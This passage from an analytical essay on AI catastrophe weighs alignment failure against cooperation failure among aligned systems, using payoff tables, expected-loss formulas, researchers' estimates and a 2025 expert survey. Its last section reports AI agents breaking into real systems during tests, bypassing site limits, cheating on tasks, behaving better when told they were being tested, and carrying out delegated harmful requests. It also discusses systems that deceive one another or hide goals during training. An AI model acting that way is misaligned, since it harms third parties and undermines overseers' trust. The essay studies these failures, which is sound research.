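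Christiano asked for a concrete case. If America and China both had widget industries, an American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would lose out to one that charged for them, so competition wouldn't favour companies that cooperate across borders. Critch answered that fast, automated companies could make deals that benefit both sides, such as charging each other lower prices. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why AI systems that can agree on prices couldn't also agree to protect the people they work for.

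### A contract between the two boards

A participant in the 2021 debate asked why an AI chief executive wouldn't simply explain the danger to its board, propose a scheme, and approach other companies, many of which would be looking for one too. The two-board game shows what such a scheme needs. Suppose the boards can sign a contract to keep human review, which takes effect only if both sign. A company that drops review while the contract is in force pays a fine of 2. The payoffs are then:

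| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A drops review** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Keeping review is now better for A whatever B does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. Any fine above 1 would have this effect. Signing is also sensible for A, because it gets 3 if B signs, and if B refuses, there is no contract and A gets 2 as before. The same obedient AI that advised its board to drop review would therefore advise it to sign.

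A contract works just as well in the version of the game where each company gets 99 if both keep review and 1 if both drop it. A fine just above 1 is still enough, because a company gains only 1 by dropping review, but the contract is now worth 98 to each company. The worse the disaster, the more the parties can spend on preventing it and still be better off. This supports the optimists, provided the parties can overcome some obstacles.

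Each company has to find out whether the other is cheating. If an inspector catches a violation with probability *q*, the expected fine, *q* times the full fine, must exceed 1. With a fine of 2, the inspector must catch more than half of all violations. Larger fines allow weaker inspection, but a company can't pay more than it owns. The contract also isn't worth signing if inspection costs each company more than 1.

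Somebody must also collect the fine. A court can do that for two companies in one country, but two countries usually don't have one. AI systems might manage without a court if they could read each other's code, because each could run a program that keeps review only if the other's program would do the same. Kosoy argued that an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small chance that others were doing so.

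This is right if the systems can read each other perfectly. Suppose instead that an uncooperative AI, which always drops review, can pass for a cooperative one with probability *e*. When it succeeds it gets 4 and its victim 1, and when it fails both drop review and get 2. Two cooperative systems always recognise each other and get 3 each. If a fraction *p* of the other systems are cooperative, a cooperative system gets 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(2 − *e*) on average and an uncooperative one gets 2 + 2*ep*. Cooperation pays better when

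*p* > *e*/(1 − *e*).

If nobody can cheat, cooperation is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of meeting a cooperative partner. If cheating succeeds 10 per cent of the time, at least 11 per cent of the others must be cooperative, and if it succeeds a third of the time, at least half must be. If it succeeds half the time or more, cooperation is never worthwhile.

Nobody knows how low AI systems could push *e*. An AI that lets another inspect its code must prove that it really runs that code and has no different copies elsewhere that will start up later. A trusted third party could run both systems on its own machines, but the two sides would have to agree on that third party. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, expected very capable systems to be better than people at proving their commitments. (AGI, or artificial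 general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) When readers asked how a system could tell a true copy from a fake, the reply was that such systems might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee, but might equally find new ways to deceive one another.

*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario from 2025, describes another solution, in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI whose overriding task is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. Each side would then have to check only this system, which it helped to build, rather than everything its rival owns. But each country would still have to trust its own AI to notice any flaw the other side had hidden in the design.

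### When the parties know different things

Even a contract that a court would enforce can fail if the parties don't know enough about each other. Suppose company A might be unusually good at working without review. If it is, A gets 3.5 and B only 1 when both drop review, so A would turn down a contract that gives each company 3. B could persuade A to sign by paying it 0.6, which would leave A with 3.6 and B with 2.4. But an ordinary A, which would sign without payment, has an incentive to pretend to be unusually good.

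If B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is unusual, offering no payment gives B 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average, while offering 0.6 gives it 2.4. B therefore offers nothing, and one time in five the deal fails, even though both companies would have gained from it and B's AI gave its board the best possible advice. The political scientist James Fearon explained many wars between rational states in a similar way, and named the inability to make binding promises as the other main cause.

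A could solve the problem by proving which kind of company it is, but the records that prove it might also help B compete. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can set conditions for revealing information. A's AI could commit to opening the records only if B's AI has committed not to exploit them. Earlier research on programs that read each other's code had solved the prisoner's dilemma for parties that already knew all the relevant facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with private information can also reach an outcome that can't be improved for everyone at once, without a mediator. They also describe how programs could carry out such commitments. The theorem describes ideal cooperation, so it shows what would be possible if verification worked.

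Competition law can block even a simple deal. Critch mentioned it in passing as one reason why boards don't bargain with each other. Such laws generally forbid rivals from agreeing to limit how they compete, because these agreements often raise prices. A pact to automate more slowly can look much like a cartel, and some companies might use safety as an excuse to form one. A law that requires every company to keep human review would avoid this problem. It has the same effect on the game as the fine, doesn't require the companies to agree, and also binds companies that enter the market later.

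### Would governments step in?

Shulman thought governments would strike such deals if their AI advisers were honest. AI systems that served their principals well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe would tell leaders that an unregulated race would kill everyone, including the leaders. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown. When Shulman wrote, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

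Shulman thought nuclear deterrence was a better comparison for AI than climate change, which many people use. Each country gains by leaving the sacrifices on climate to others, but leaders facing an AI disaster would be trying to save their own lives. He made an important exception for the case where AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could react, because there would then be too many parties to bargain with.

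Critch asked whether Shulman was sure that America and China wouldn't both keep giving up control of their AI, and put the chance of such a race ending in extinction at 10 per cent or more. Shulman conceded that the two countries might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. His argument works best against dangers that people can see when they arrive. In Critch's example of the two cultures, the change is so gradual that no one ever feels the need to call a meeting. A good adviser could still forecast where the change was heading, but leaders would have to ask for that forecast and then act on it, even though it concerned the distant future.

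*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a later essay, is less confident that the present peace would last. It argues that AI could advance military technology so quickly that some of the conditions that keep the peace would disappear. It therefore recommends ensuring that all decision-makers understand the strategic situation, and building support for commitments to share the power that comes from AI, so that nobody gains by starting a war. On this view, governments could strike the deal Shulman expects, but only if someone prepared it.

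Another participant in the 2021 debate answered Shulman with a version of the Flash War in which every AI system is loyal. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be excellent at them. The systems promise instant retaliation for various kinds of attack and, in good faith, recommend these promises to their leaders as the safest strategy. Then something triggers the retaliation. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their AI systems are still their best hope, and the systems fight until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

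Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that were so bad at them. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should be reasonably good at forecasting the risk of war, so the war shouldn't come as a surprise. The other participant replied that leaders might see the systems do well in many fields and assume they would do well in this one too. Competition could discourage careful testing, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

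The disagreement is more about whether the systems are competent than whether they are loyal, and an aligned system can still be incompetent. The pressure to remove people from decisions also depends on how fast the weapons are. Missiles take time to arrive, so a country that can absorb a first strike has little reason to let a machine respond within seconds. The pressure is greater in cyberwar or short-range fighting, where weapons act faster than people can decide.

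### When aligned systems would still fight

Clifton and colleagues published their analysis as a series of three posts for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. They asked when technical work aimed specifically at conflict would reduce its risk beyond what work on alignment already does. In their account, two things must be true:

- Very capable AI systems don't always avoid conflict by themselves. Either some of them don't regard conflict as costly, so that no outcome exists that all of them prefer to it, or systems that are able to fight are not yet able to make the deals that would prevent fighting.
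- Alignment isn't the whole answer. Either aligned systems can still get into conflicts that their principals wouldn't want, or people can reduce conflict even between systems that are not aligned.

They count only what they call *unendorsed* conflict, which results from decisions that none of the human principals would approve after proper reflection. If rulers want a war and their AI systems fight it well, the problem is the rulers' motives, which better AI design won't fix.

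The Center on Long-Term Risk series also sorts the causes of conflict between rational agents. The two-board game can illustrate each of them:

| Cause | In the two-board game | Do binding commitments and proof of private facts solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | B doesn't know how well A would do without review | Yes, if they are available |
| Inability to commit | Neither board can trust the other to keep review | Yes, if they are available |
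| Miscoordination | Each AI commits itself to sign only if the other company pays | Not by themselves |
| Conflict-prone preferences | Each AI cares only about its company's lead over the other | Not by themselves |

Miscoordination can get worse as commitments become easier to make. Suppose A's AI announces that it will sign only if B pays 0.5, and at the same moment B's AI announces that it will sign only if A pays 0.5. Either demand could succeed if the other side gave way, but if both are binding, the companies sign no contract and each gets 2.

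The last row describes a kind of spite. If an AI values its company's profit minus its rival's, the outcome is worth 3 − 3 = 0 with the contract and 2 − 2 = 0 without it, so the AI has no reason to pay anything for a deal.

Most of these difficulties would matter less if the systems consulted their principals. In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last part of the series, Clifton and colleagues argue that aligned systems fight an unendorsed war only if they lack some skill at cooperation or misunderstand what their principals want in a conflict, and consultation also fails to correct the problem. An aligned AI should check with its principal before doing anything irreversible, so consultation should prevent many disasters.

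Clifton and colleagues give several ways it could fail. A principal might approve an AI design early on, then find that it cannot prove its commitments and cannot be replaced. An AI might unintentionally distort its principal's judgement, so that the principal approves something they would once have rejected. A catastrophe might also leave people unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood them.

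Early in the development of very powerful AI, the tools for cooperation may be risky to use, since a country that opens its systems to inspection also exposes their weaknesses. In such cases, an AI could perhaps make the right deal later but has to act sooner. Whether this happens depends on how fast very powerful AI arrives, which the optimists in the 2021 debate mostly didn't discuss.

The claim that people can reduce conflict between AI systems even when alignment fails rests on an example. If developers train several systems side by side and keep whichever scores highest, a system that lowers its rivals' scores is more likely to be kept, and training may give it the goal of harming others. Developers can remove this pressure by no longer rewarding systems for beating each other, even if they can't tell what other goals the systems have learned. But they must do so early, before a system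 understands its training well enough to behave as expected while keeping other goals.

Clifton and colleagues note that AI systems that cooperate better with each other may also collude at the expense of humans, but they leave the size of that risk open. Collusion is mainly a danger when the systems are misaligned, since a loyal system would refuse a deal that harmed its own principal. But it could still accept one that harmed everybody else. For example, a pact between the two AI chief executives could protect both companies' profits and leave customers with worse and more expensive products.

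*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that people want different things, so AI systems that serve them faithfully will have conflicting aims and will act on them too quickly for existing human procedures to settle the disputes. It argues that no AI can act as the judge, because no AI has the trust of everyone affected, and concludes that only democratic procedures can produce a settlement that people respect. That conclusion is too strong for the two boards, who could settle their problem by signing an agreement. It is more convincing for the outsiders whom an unreviewed AI might hurt, because an AI that serves one of the boards has no instruction to bargain for them.

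## Which kind of failure accounts for more of the expected loss?

If AI systems can avoid some disasters by bargaining but not others, both kinds of failure remain possible. Comparing them requires estimating how likely each is and how bad it would be. Several researchers have published estimates, but few correspond exactly to either alignment failure or cooperation failure.

### A formula with two terms

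Suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe in two ways. Either AI systems don't pursue what their principals want, or they do and the principals' dealings with each other go wrong. Then

expected loss = *p* × *L*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*₂

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophic alignment failure, *q* is the chance of a catastrophic cooperation failure if alignment succeeds, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are how bad those failures would be, respectively. The factor (1 − *p*) appears because *q* applies only if alignment succeeds.

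If both catastrophes are equally bad, we can set each loss to 1. With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.10, alignment failure contributes 0.20 to the expected loss and cooperation failure contributes 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08. With *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.30, alignment failure contributes 0.05 and cooperation failure contributes 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. Both pairs of numbers are invented, but neither is absurd, and alignment failure contributes more in the first case while cooperation failure contributes more in the second.

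The two contributions are equal when

*q* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *L*₁/*L*₂

Cooperation failure accounts for more of the expected loss if *q* is above this value.

| Chance of alignment failure (*p*) | Break-even *q* if the losses are equal | Break-even *q* if alignment failure is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | impossible |

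When alignment failure is unlikely, the comparison is roughly between *p* and *q*. As alignment failure becomes more likely, cooperation has to fail in a larger share of the futures where alignment succeeds to account for as much expected loss. If the two failures would cause equal losses, alignment failure always accounts for more once its probability exceeds 50 per cent.

Part of this effect arises because the formula counts every future in which both failures would have happened as an alignment failure. If each failure has a 60 per cent chance, the alignment term is 0.60 and the cooperation term is only 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. For the same reason, solving alignment completely would reduce the expected loss by less than the alignment term. With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.10, the expected loss would fall from 0.28 to 0.10, a reduction of 0.18 rather than 0.20, because cooperation could still fail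 in the futures where alignment would otherwise have failed.

### When both failures contribute

A bigger problem is that the formula assigns each catastrophe to a single kind of failure. The two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beachfront road show why this can be impossible. In the original version, both passengers valued the motorway at 6 and the beachfront at 2, and sharing a road reduced its value to each of them by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront.

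Now suppose the first passenger values the beachfront at 8 and the motorway at 4, but their car still uses the original values. Both cars take the motorway, so the first passenger gets 4 − 3 = 1 and the second gets 6 − 3 = 3, a total of 4. The best possible total is 8 + 6 = 14, with the first car on the beachfront and the second on the motorway, so the passengers lose 10 between them.

Engineers could teach the first car its passenger's tastes. It would then take the beachfront without any negotiation, and the total would be 14. Alternatively, they could leave its values alone and teach the cars to make deals. The cars would then toss a coin for the motorway, because each expects 4 that way instead of 3. Half the time the first car takes the beachfront and the total is 14. The other half, the second car takes it and the total is 4 + 2 = 6, so the average is 10.

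| Total value for both passengers | Cars can't make deals | Cars can make deals |
|---|---|---|
| **First car misaligned** | 4 | 10 |
| **First car aligned** | 14 | 14 |

Alignment alone removes the whole loss of 10, and deal-making alone removes 6. These amounts can't be each failure's share of the loss, because together they make up 160 per cent of it.

Game theorists can make the shares add up with the *Shapley value*, which averages each improvement's contribution over every order in which the improvements could arrive. Alignment adds 10 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 7. Deal-making adds 6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 3. Critch suggested this measure in 2021 when he predicted that if humanity keeps its place, technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance will deserve more of the credit than alignment. But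 the calculation requires all four totals, and nobody knows their equivalents for AI and human survival.

Sourbut and colleagues proved a more general result about delegation games, their name for situations like this one. They separate problems of control from problems of cooperation, and within each they separate alignment (whether preferences match) from capability (how well the players pursue their preferences). They then show how these four measures affect the principals' welfare. A simplified version uses two totals, the principals' welfare and the agents' welfare by their own values. If the two never differ by more than *D*, the principals' loss can't exceed the agents' own shortfall plus 2*D*. In the example, the cars get 6 out of a possible 8 by their own values, a shortfall of 2. The totals differ by at most 6, so the passengers can lose at most 2 + 12 = 14, and they actually lose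 10. Such a limit shows which improvements would guarantee a good result, but not how much of an actual loss each failure caused. It also requires numbers for everyone's preferences, which researchers have in a game but not for companies or countries.

Outside games, one kind of failure can also cause the other. Carl Shulman argued in 2021 that loyal AI advisers would warn governments of a disaster. He also called competition the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause one. A company in a race might skip tests that would have revealed a dangerous flaw. If the system then causes harm by doing something the company doesn't want, that is an alignment failure caused by the companies' failure to cooperate.

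Katja Grace, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has described a case that is even harder to classify. In it, business AI systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep many 21st-century companies thriving. This satisfies the AI systems' own values, but it happens only because people like Bob, a businessman, knowingly preferred it to a long human future in which their companies did less well. Grace asks whether this is misuse, misalignment or an accident, since the engineers and legislators who left the decision to Bob may never have intended to do so. Using the formula would require choosing one of these categories.

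### Estimates by individual researchers

In the 2021 debate, Critch saw at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would race to the bottom, each gradually giving up control over its technology and the safety of what that technology does, until humanity involuntarily went extinct. He put the chance of a "unipolar" takeover of the world, by a single power, at no more than about 3 per cent. He phrased both figures as bets. He wrote that both probabilities had fallen considerably over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the technology industry.

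The two figures divide catastrophes by the number of powers involved, not by whether the AI systems served their principals. They therefore don't give values for the two terms of the formula, even though the figure for races between many parties is more than three times the figure for unipolar takeovers. A race between many parties can end in an alignment failure. Shulman replied that an AI rebellion involving software from several companies or countries was a substantial possibility, because a developer that spends nothing on alignment could outcompete the others. Critch's race could include that case. A unipolar takeover could also be the work of a person whose AI is perfectly obedient.

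Critch came closer to the right distinction in the discussion under his November 2020 post, where he put the "plurality" of his probability of existential failure (the largest share, but possibly less than half) on causes other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. He also wrote that processes like the one in the Production Web accounted for most of his probability of extinction from transformative AI. He gave no value for *p* or *q* in either statement, but both imply that he expected more of the loss to come from outside single-principal alignment.

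Shulman took the opposite view. He thought reasonably effective one-to-one alignment, by which he meant systems that try to help their users and don't lie to them or murder them, would eliminate a "supermajority" of the risk. He gave no numbers. If a supermajority means at least two thirds, perfect alignment must leave no more than a third of the original expected loss. With equal losses, that requires

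*q* ≤ *p*/(2 + *p*)

The chance of a cooperation failure among aligned systems could be at most about 9 per cent for *p* = 0.20, and at most 2.4 per cent for *p* = 0.05. Shulman's claim is therefore easy to accept for someone who thinks alignment failure is fairly likely, but harder for someone who doesn't.

Christiano, who had argued against Critch in the same debate, published a fuller set of figures in April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 per cent for a later takeover by systems that AI builds. He added a 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, around the time when AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave another 15 per cent to other ways of irreversibly spoiling the future during that period, such as a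 permanent dystopia or unwise commitments, for a total of 46 per cent. He warned that the figures were very rough and changed from day to day.

If we treat takeover as the alignment failure, *p* is 0.22 and the break-even value of *q* is 0.28. If everything else counts as cooperation failure, *q* is 0.24/0.78, or about 0.31, slightly above break-even. If only the deaths from other causes count, *q* is 0.09/0.78, or about 0.12, and alignment failure accounts for more than twice as much of the expected loss as cooperation failure. The two are much closer if we compare only deaths on both sides. Christiano didn't expect every takeover to kill most people, so he gave an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of a takeover, against 9 per cent for the other causes.

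So even a leading advocate of alignment research expected much of the danger to come from other sources, though not all of that is cooperation failure. Terrorists who cause a disaster haven't missed an outcome they would have preferred, and a society can make unwise commitments without any rival. Christiano's figures are consistent with alignment failure accounting for somewhat more of the expected loss than cooperation failure, but not for nearly all of it.

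In 2024 Critch put the chance of losing control of AI at 35 per cent. He treated "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries gradually come to serve each other and stop meeting human needs, as a separate danger that could follow even if people avoid losing control. This is the Production Web under another name. If we took the 35 per cent as *p*, cooperation would have to fail in more than 54 per cent of the remaining futures to account for more of the loss. The 35 per cent isn't comparable with his 3 per cent from 2021, because people can lose control to many systems at once as well as to one.

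| Who and when | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | Race to the bottom between cultures that ends in extinction this century | at least 10% |
| Critch, 2021 | A single power takes over the world | at most about 3% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most people die for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Christiano, 2023 | The future is irreversibly spoiled in some other way | 15% |
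| Critch, 2024 | Loss of control of AI | 35% |

### A survey of 272 experts

A larger group might at least even out personal quirks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

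The researchers took 24 kinds of risk from an existing catalogue. Experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they claimed to know about, covering the period up to September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk, and once for a scenario in which they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

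| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures | Experts who claimed to know the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The catalogue also has a category for multi-agent risks, on which 109 people claimed expertise. With pragmatic measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from these risks was between 5 and 10 per cent, as it was for misalignment and competitive dynamics.

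Experts appear to consider misalignment and competition about equally dangerous if nothing changes, and competition slightly less dangerous if governments and companies make an effort. The difference is too small to mean much. For competitive dynamics under business as usual, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent. Different people also rated different risks, and specialists in a danger may be especially worried about it.

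The categories also don't match the distinction between alignment failure and cooperation failure. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as an AI race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Both kinds of failure contribute to this, as in the example of the company that skips its tests. The definition leaves out competition between reliable systems, the case where Critch and his critics disagree most clearly.

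Multi-agent risks include conflict, collusion, cascading errors and new security weaknesses. Some can occur within one company's team of agents, where there is a single principal. One expert wrote that multi-agent systems were "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk on their own. Another expected millions of agents to form a dangerous system that people couldn't follow but would depend on too much to turn off.

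Misalignment covers conflict with "ethical standards or human goals or values", especially those of designers or users. An AI that faithfully helped its principal cheat everyone else could therefore count as misaligned, although it would be perfectly aligned by Critch and Christiano's definition. One expert's answer also shows the overlap, since it held governments partly responsible for preventing misalignment because only they could defuse the race between developers.

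We also can't insert the percentages into the formula. The experts estimated each risk separately, so their figure for multi-agent risks isn't conditional on alignment having succeeded, as *q* must be. Adding the percentages would count some catastrophes several times. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated, and note that they didn't ask for a combined probability.

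The survey provides even less information about how bad the losses would be. The top of the scale includes a $100 billion loss, a worldwide collapse of democracy and the end of humanity. If most misalignment catastrophes were close to human extinction and most competition catastrophes were close to a $100 billion loss, their expected losses would differ enormously even if they were equally probable. In an earlier forecasting tournament that counted only events with at least 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues give the stricter definition as one reason for the gap between those estimates and the survey's. They also note that experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful general forecasters do.

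A 2030 horizon also gives more weight to failures that can happen quickly. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might take decades, so a rater who expected it could still give it a low chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

### Which kind of progress is fastest?

Vanessa Kosoy offered a way to think about *p* and *q* in the discussion under Critch's November 2020 post. She distinguished progress in AI capability, in "atomic" alignment (fitting one AI system to one user) and in "social" alignment (fitting all AI systems together to society). The result depends on which of them keep up with capability:

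- **Outcome A.** Atomic alignment falls behind. Powerful AI serves no user, and the future contains almost nothing people value.
- **Outcome B.** Atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't. AI serves a small minority, which gains absolute power and abuses it, or factions fight wars.
- **Outcome C.** Both keep up, and AI serves humanity as a whole.

Kosoy generally ranked C above B and B above A, though she could imagine versions of B worse than A. She was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus, because that depends on the relative speeds.

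As a toy calculation, suppose dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 20 years, atomic alignment takes 4 years, and social alignment takes 10. The result is A if capability arrives in the first 4 years and B if it arrives between years 4 and 10.

| Assumptions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives within 20 years | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Capability arrives within 10 years | 40% | 60% | 0% |
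| Capability arrives within 5 years | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Within 20 years, but atomic alignment needs only 2 years | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Within 20 years, but social alignment needs only 6 years | 20% | 10% | 70% |

If A and B are equally bad, social failures account for more of the loss when capability arrives within 10 or 20 years. When it arrives within 5 years, alignment failures account for four times as much of the loss as social failures. People who expect very powerful AI soon therefore have a reason to give *p* more weight, even if they agree with others about how hard each problem is.

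Faster work on atomic alignment alone, as in the fourth row, turns some type A futures into type B futures. The gain depends entirely on how much better B is than A. Christiano and Shulman expected well-aligned AI to help people solve the remaining problems quickly, and the last row could describe that case. Much of the disagreement in 2021 was about how long the gap between atomic and social alignment would last.

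In a later reply, Kosoy explained that the kind of danger also depends on how much AI power money can buy. If large investments produce much stronger AI than moderate ones, a single project may dominate, and the outcome depends on who controls it and how. If large investments add little, people's personal AI systems together have at least as much power as those of companies and governments. The systems then have to coordinate well with each other, and Kosoy thought it possible, but not certain, that any sufficiently capable AI would. Between these extremes, there are many powerful AI systems but far fewer than there are people. In that case, Kosoy thought companies and governments would use their capital to gain power until everyone else became irrelevant, unless regulation spread AI widely.

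Only part of outcome B is a cooperation failure in the sense used here. A war that leaves every faction worse off is one, because all of them would have preferred another outcome, but a minority that takes absolute power and enjoys it has not missed an outcome it would have preferred. Christiano made a similar point in reply to Kosoy, writing that Critch seemed more worried about failures in which nobody gets what they want. The formula leaves out the successful minority, so a complete account would need a third term for people who use obedient AI against everyone else. That term may not be small, since the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation in the 2025 survey was 11 per cent even with pragmatic measures, higher than for either misalignment or competitive dynamics.

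Kosoy also described how progress on one problem could make the other worse. If atomic alignment is flawed, it may be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating, because misaligned systems that work well together are harder to stop. Training AI systems to cooperate could then reduce *q* while increasing *p* or *L*₁.

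## What have experiments and incidents shown so far?

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of either kind, so estimates of *p* and *q* depend mostly on judgement. Since 2025, researchers have tested thousands of AI agents in groups, and AI companies have disclosed accidents in which their agents broke into real computer systems. This evidence, much of it labelled "multi-agent", bears directly on cooperation failure only if the agents act for parties with different interests.

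### One principal, one system

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unwanted action that its Claude models took on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its own tool for opening web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

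Four earlier cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. In part of the same test, it worked out that an account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

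These are single/single cases and mostly alignment failures, since Anthropic was the only principal and did not want any of this behavior. Axios noted that the models seemed to be trying to finish the assigned test and showed no sign of having their own goals.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

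Tests may understate how often models cheat. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own cyber tests, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls tentative, that added one line to a task stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

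### One principal, many systems

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of teams of AI agents with single agents. It uses 12 tasks in which the profitable choice conflicts with the ethical one. In ten of them, an AI consultancy writes business proposals, and each task is modelled on conduct that a US federal agency has punished. In the other two, a software team builds a news recommender and a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

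In one consultancy task, a regional bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable borrowers, on the grounds that this was predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. Shen and colleagues scored this proposal 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A team built on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and repeatedly offering to refinance their loans. That proposal scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

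An AI grader gave these marks, using the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. People who rated 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing who had produced them also scored single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 to 0.38. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned perfect marks, but about 78 per cent of the ethics gap remained after Shen and colleagues removed all refusals. This may be because, in the transcripts, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't think about the whole proposal. Some also ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns, and then stopped writing to them.

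The agents all worked for one client, so this is single/multi delegation. It's less clear that the team failed its principal, because the bank asked for more profit and the team offered more than the single agent did. But the team neglected the developer's rules, which would have harmed borrowers. The gap between the team and the single agent also depends on the model, since Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models.

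In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one AI agent can pass a harmful request to another. They gave 49 such requests, ranging from cyberattacks to covert manipulation of shoppers, first to a single agent and then to a manager agent with a subordinate. The subordinate saw only the manager's instructions.

| Model | Requests carried out in full by a single agent (of 49) | By a manager and subordinate (of 49) |
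|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

The differences for Gemini and Kimi are two requests each, so they mean little. The large rises partly reflect pressure to finish the job, such as a deadline, which the manager's instructions included and the single agent's didn't. When Ying and colleagues removed the pressure, DeepSeek's count fell from 38 to 23, while GPT-5's rose from 18 to 20. Delegation without pressure therefore accounts for 8 of DeepSeek's 23 extra requests, and pressure for the other 15.

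Ying and colleagues call the manager agent the "principal", but it is an AI system passing on a person's request, so this is single/multi delegation too. That person wanted the harmful result, so an agent that carries out the request obeys its principal but fails to protect everyone else. The experiment therefore tests protection against misuse.

### Agents with conflicting goals

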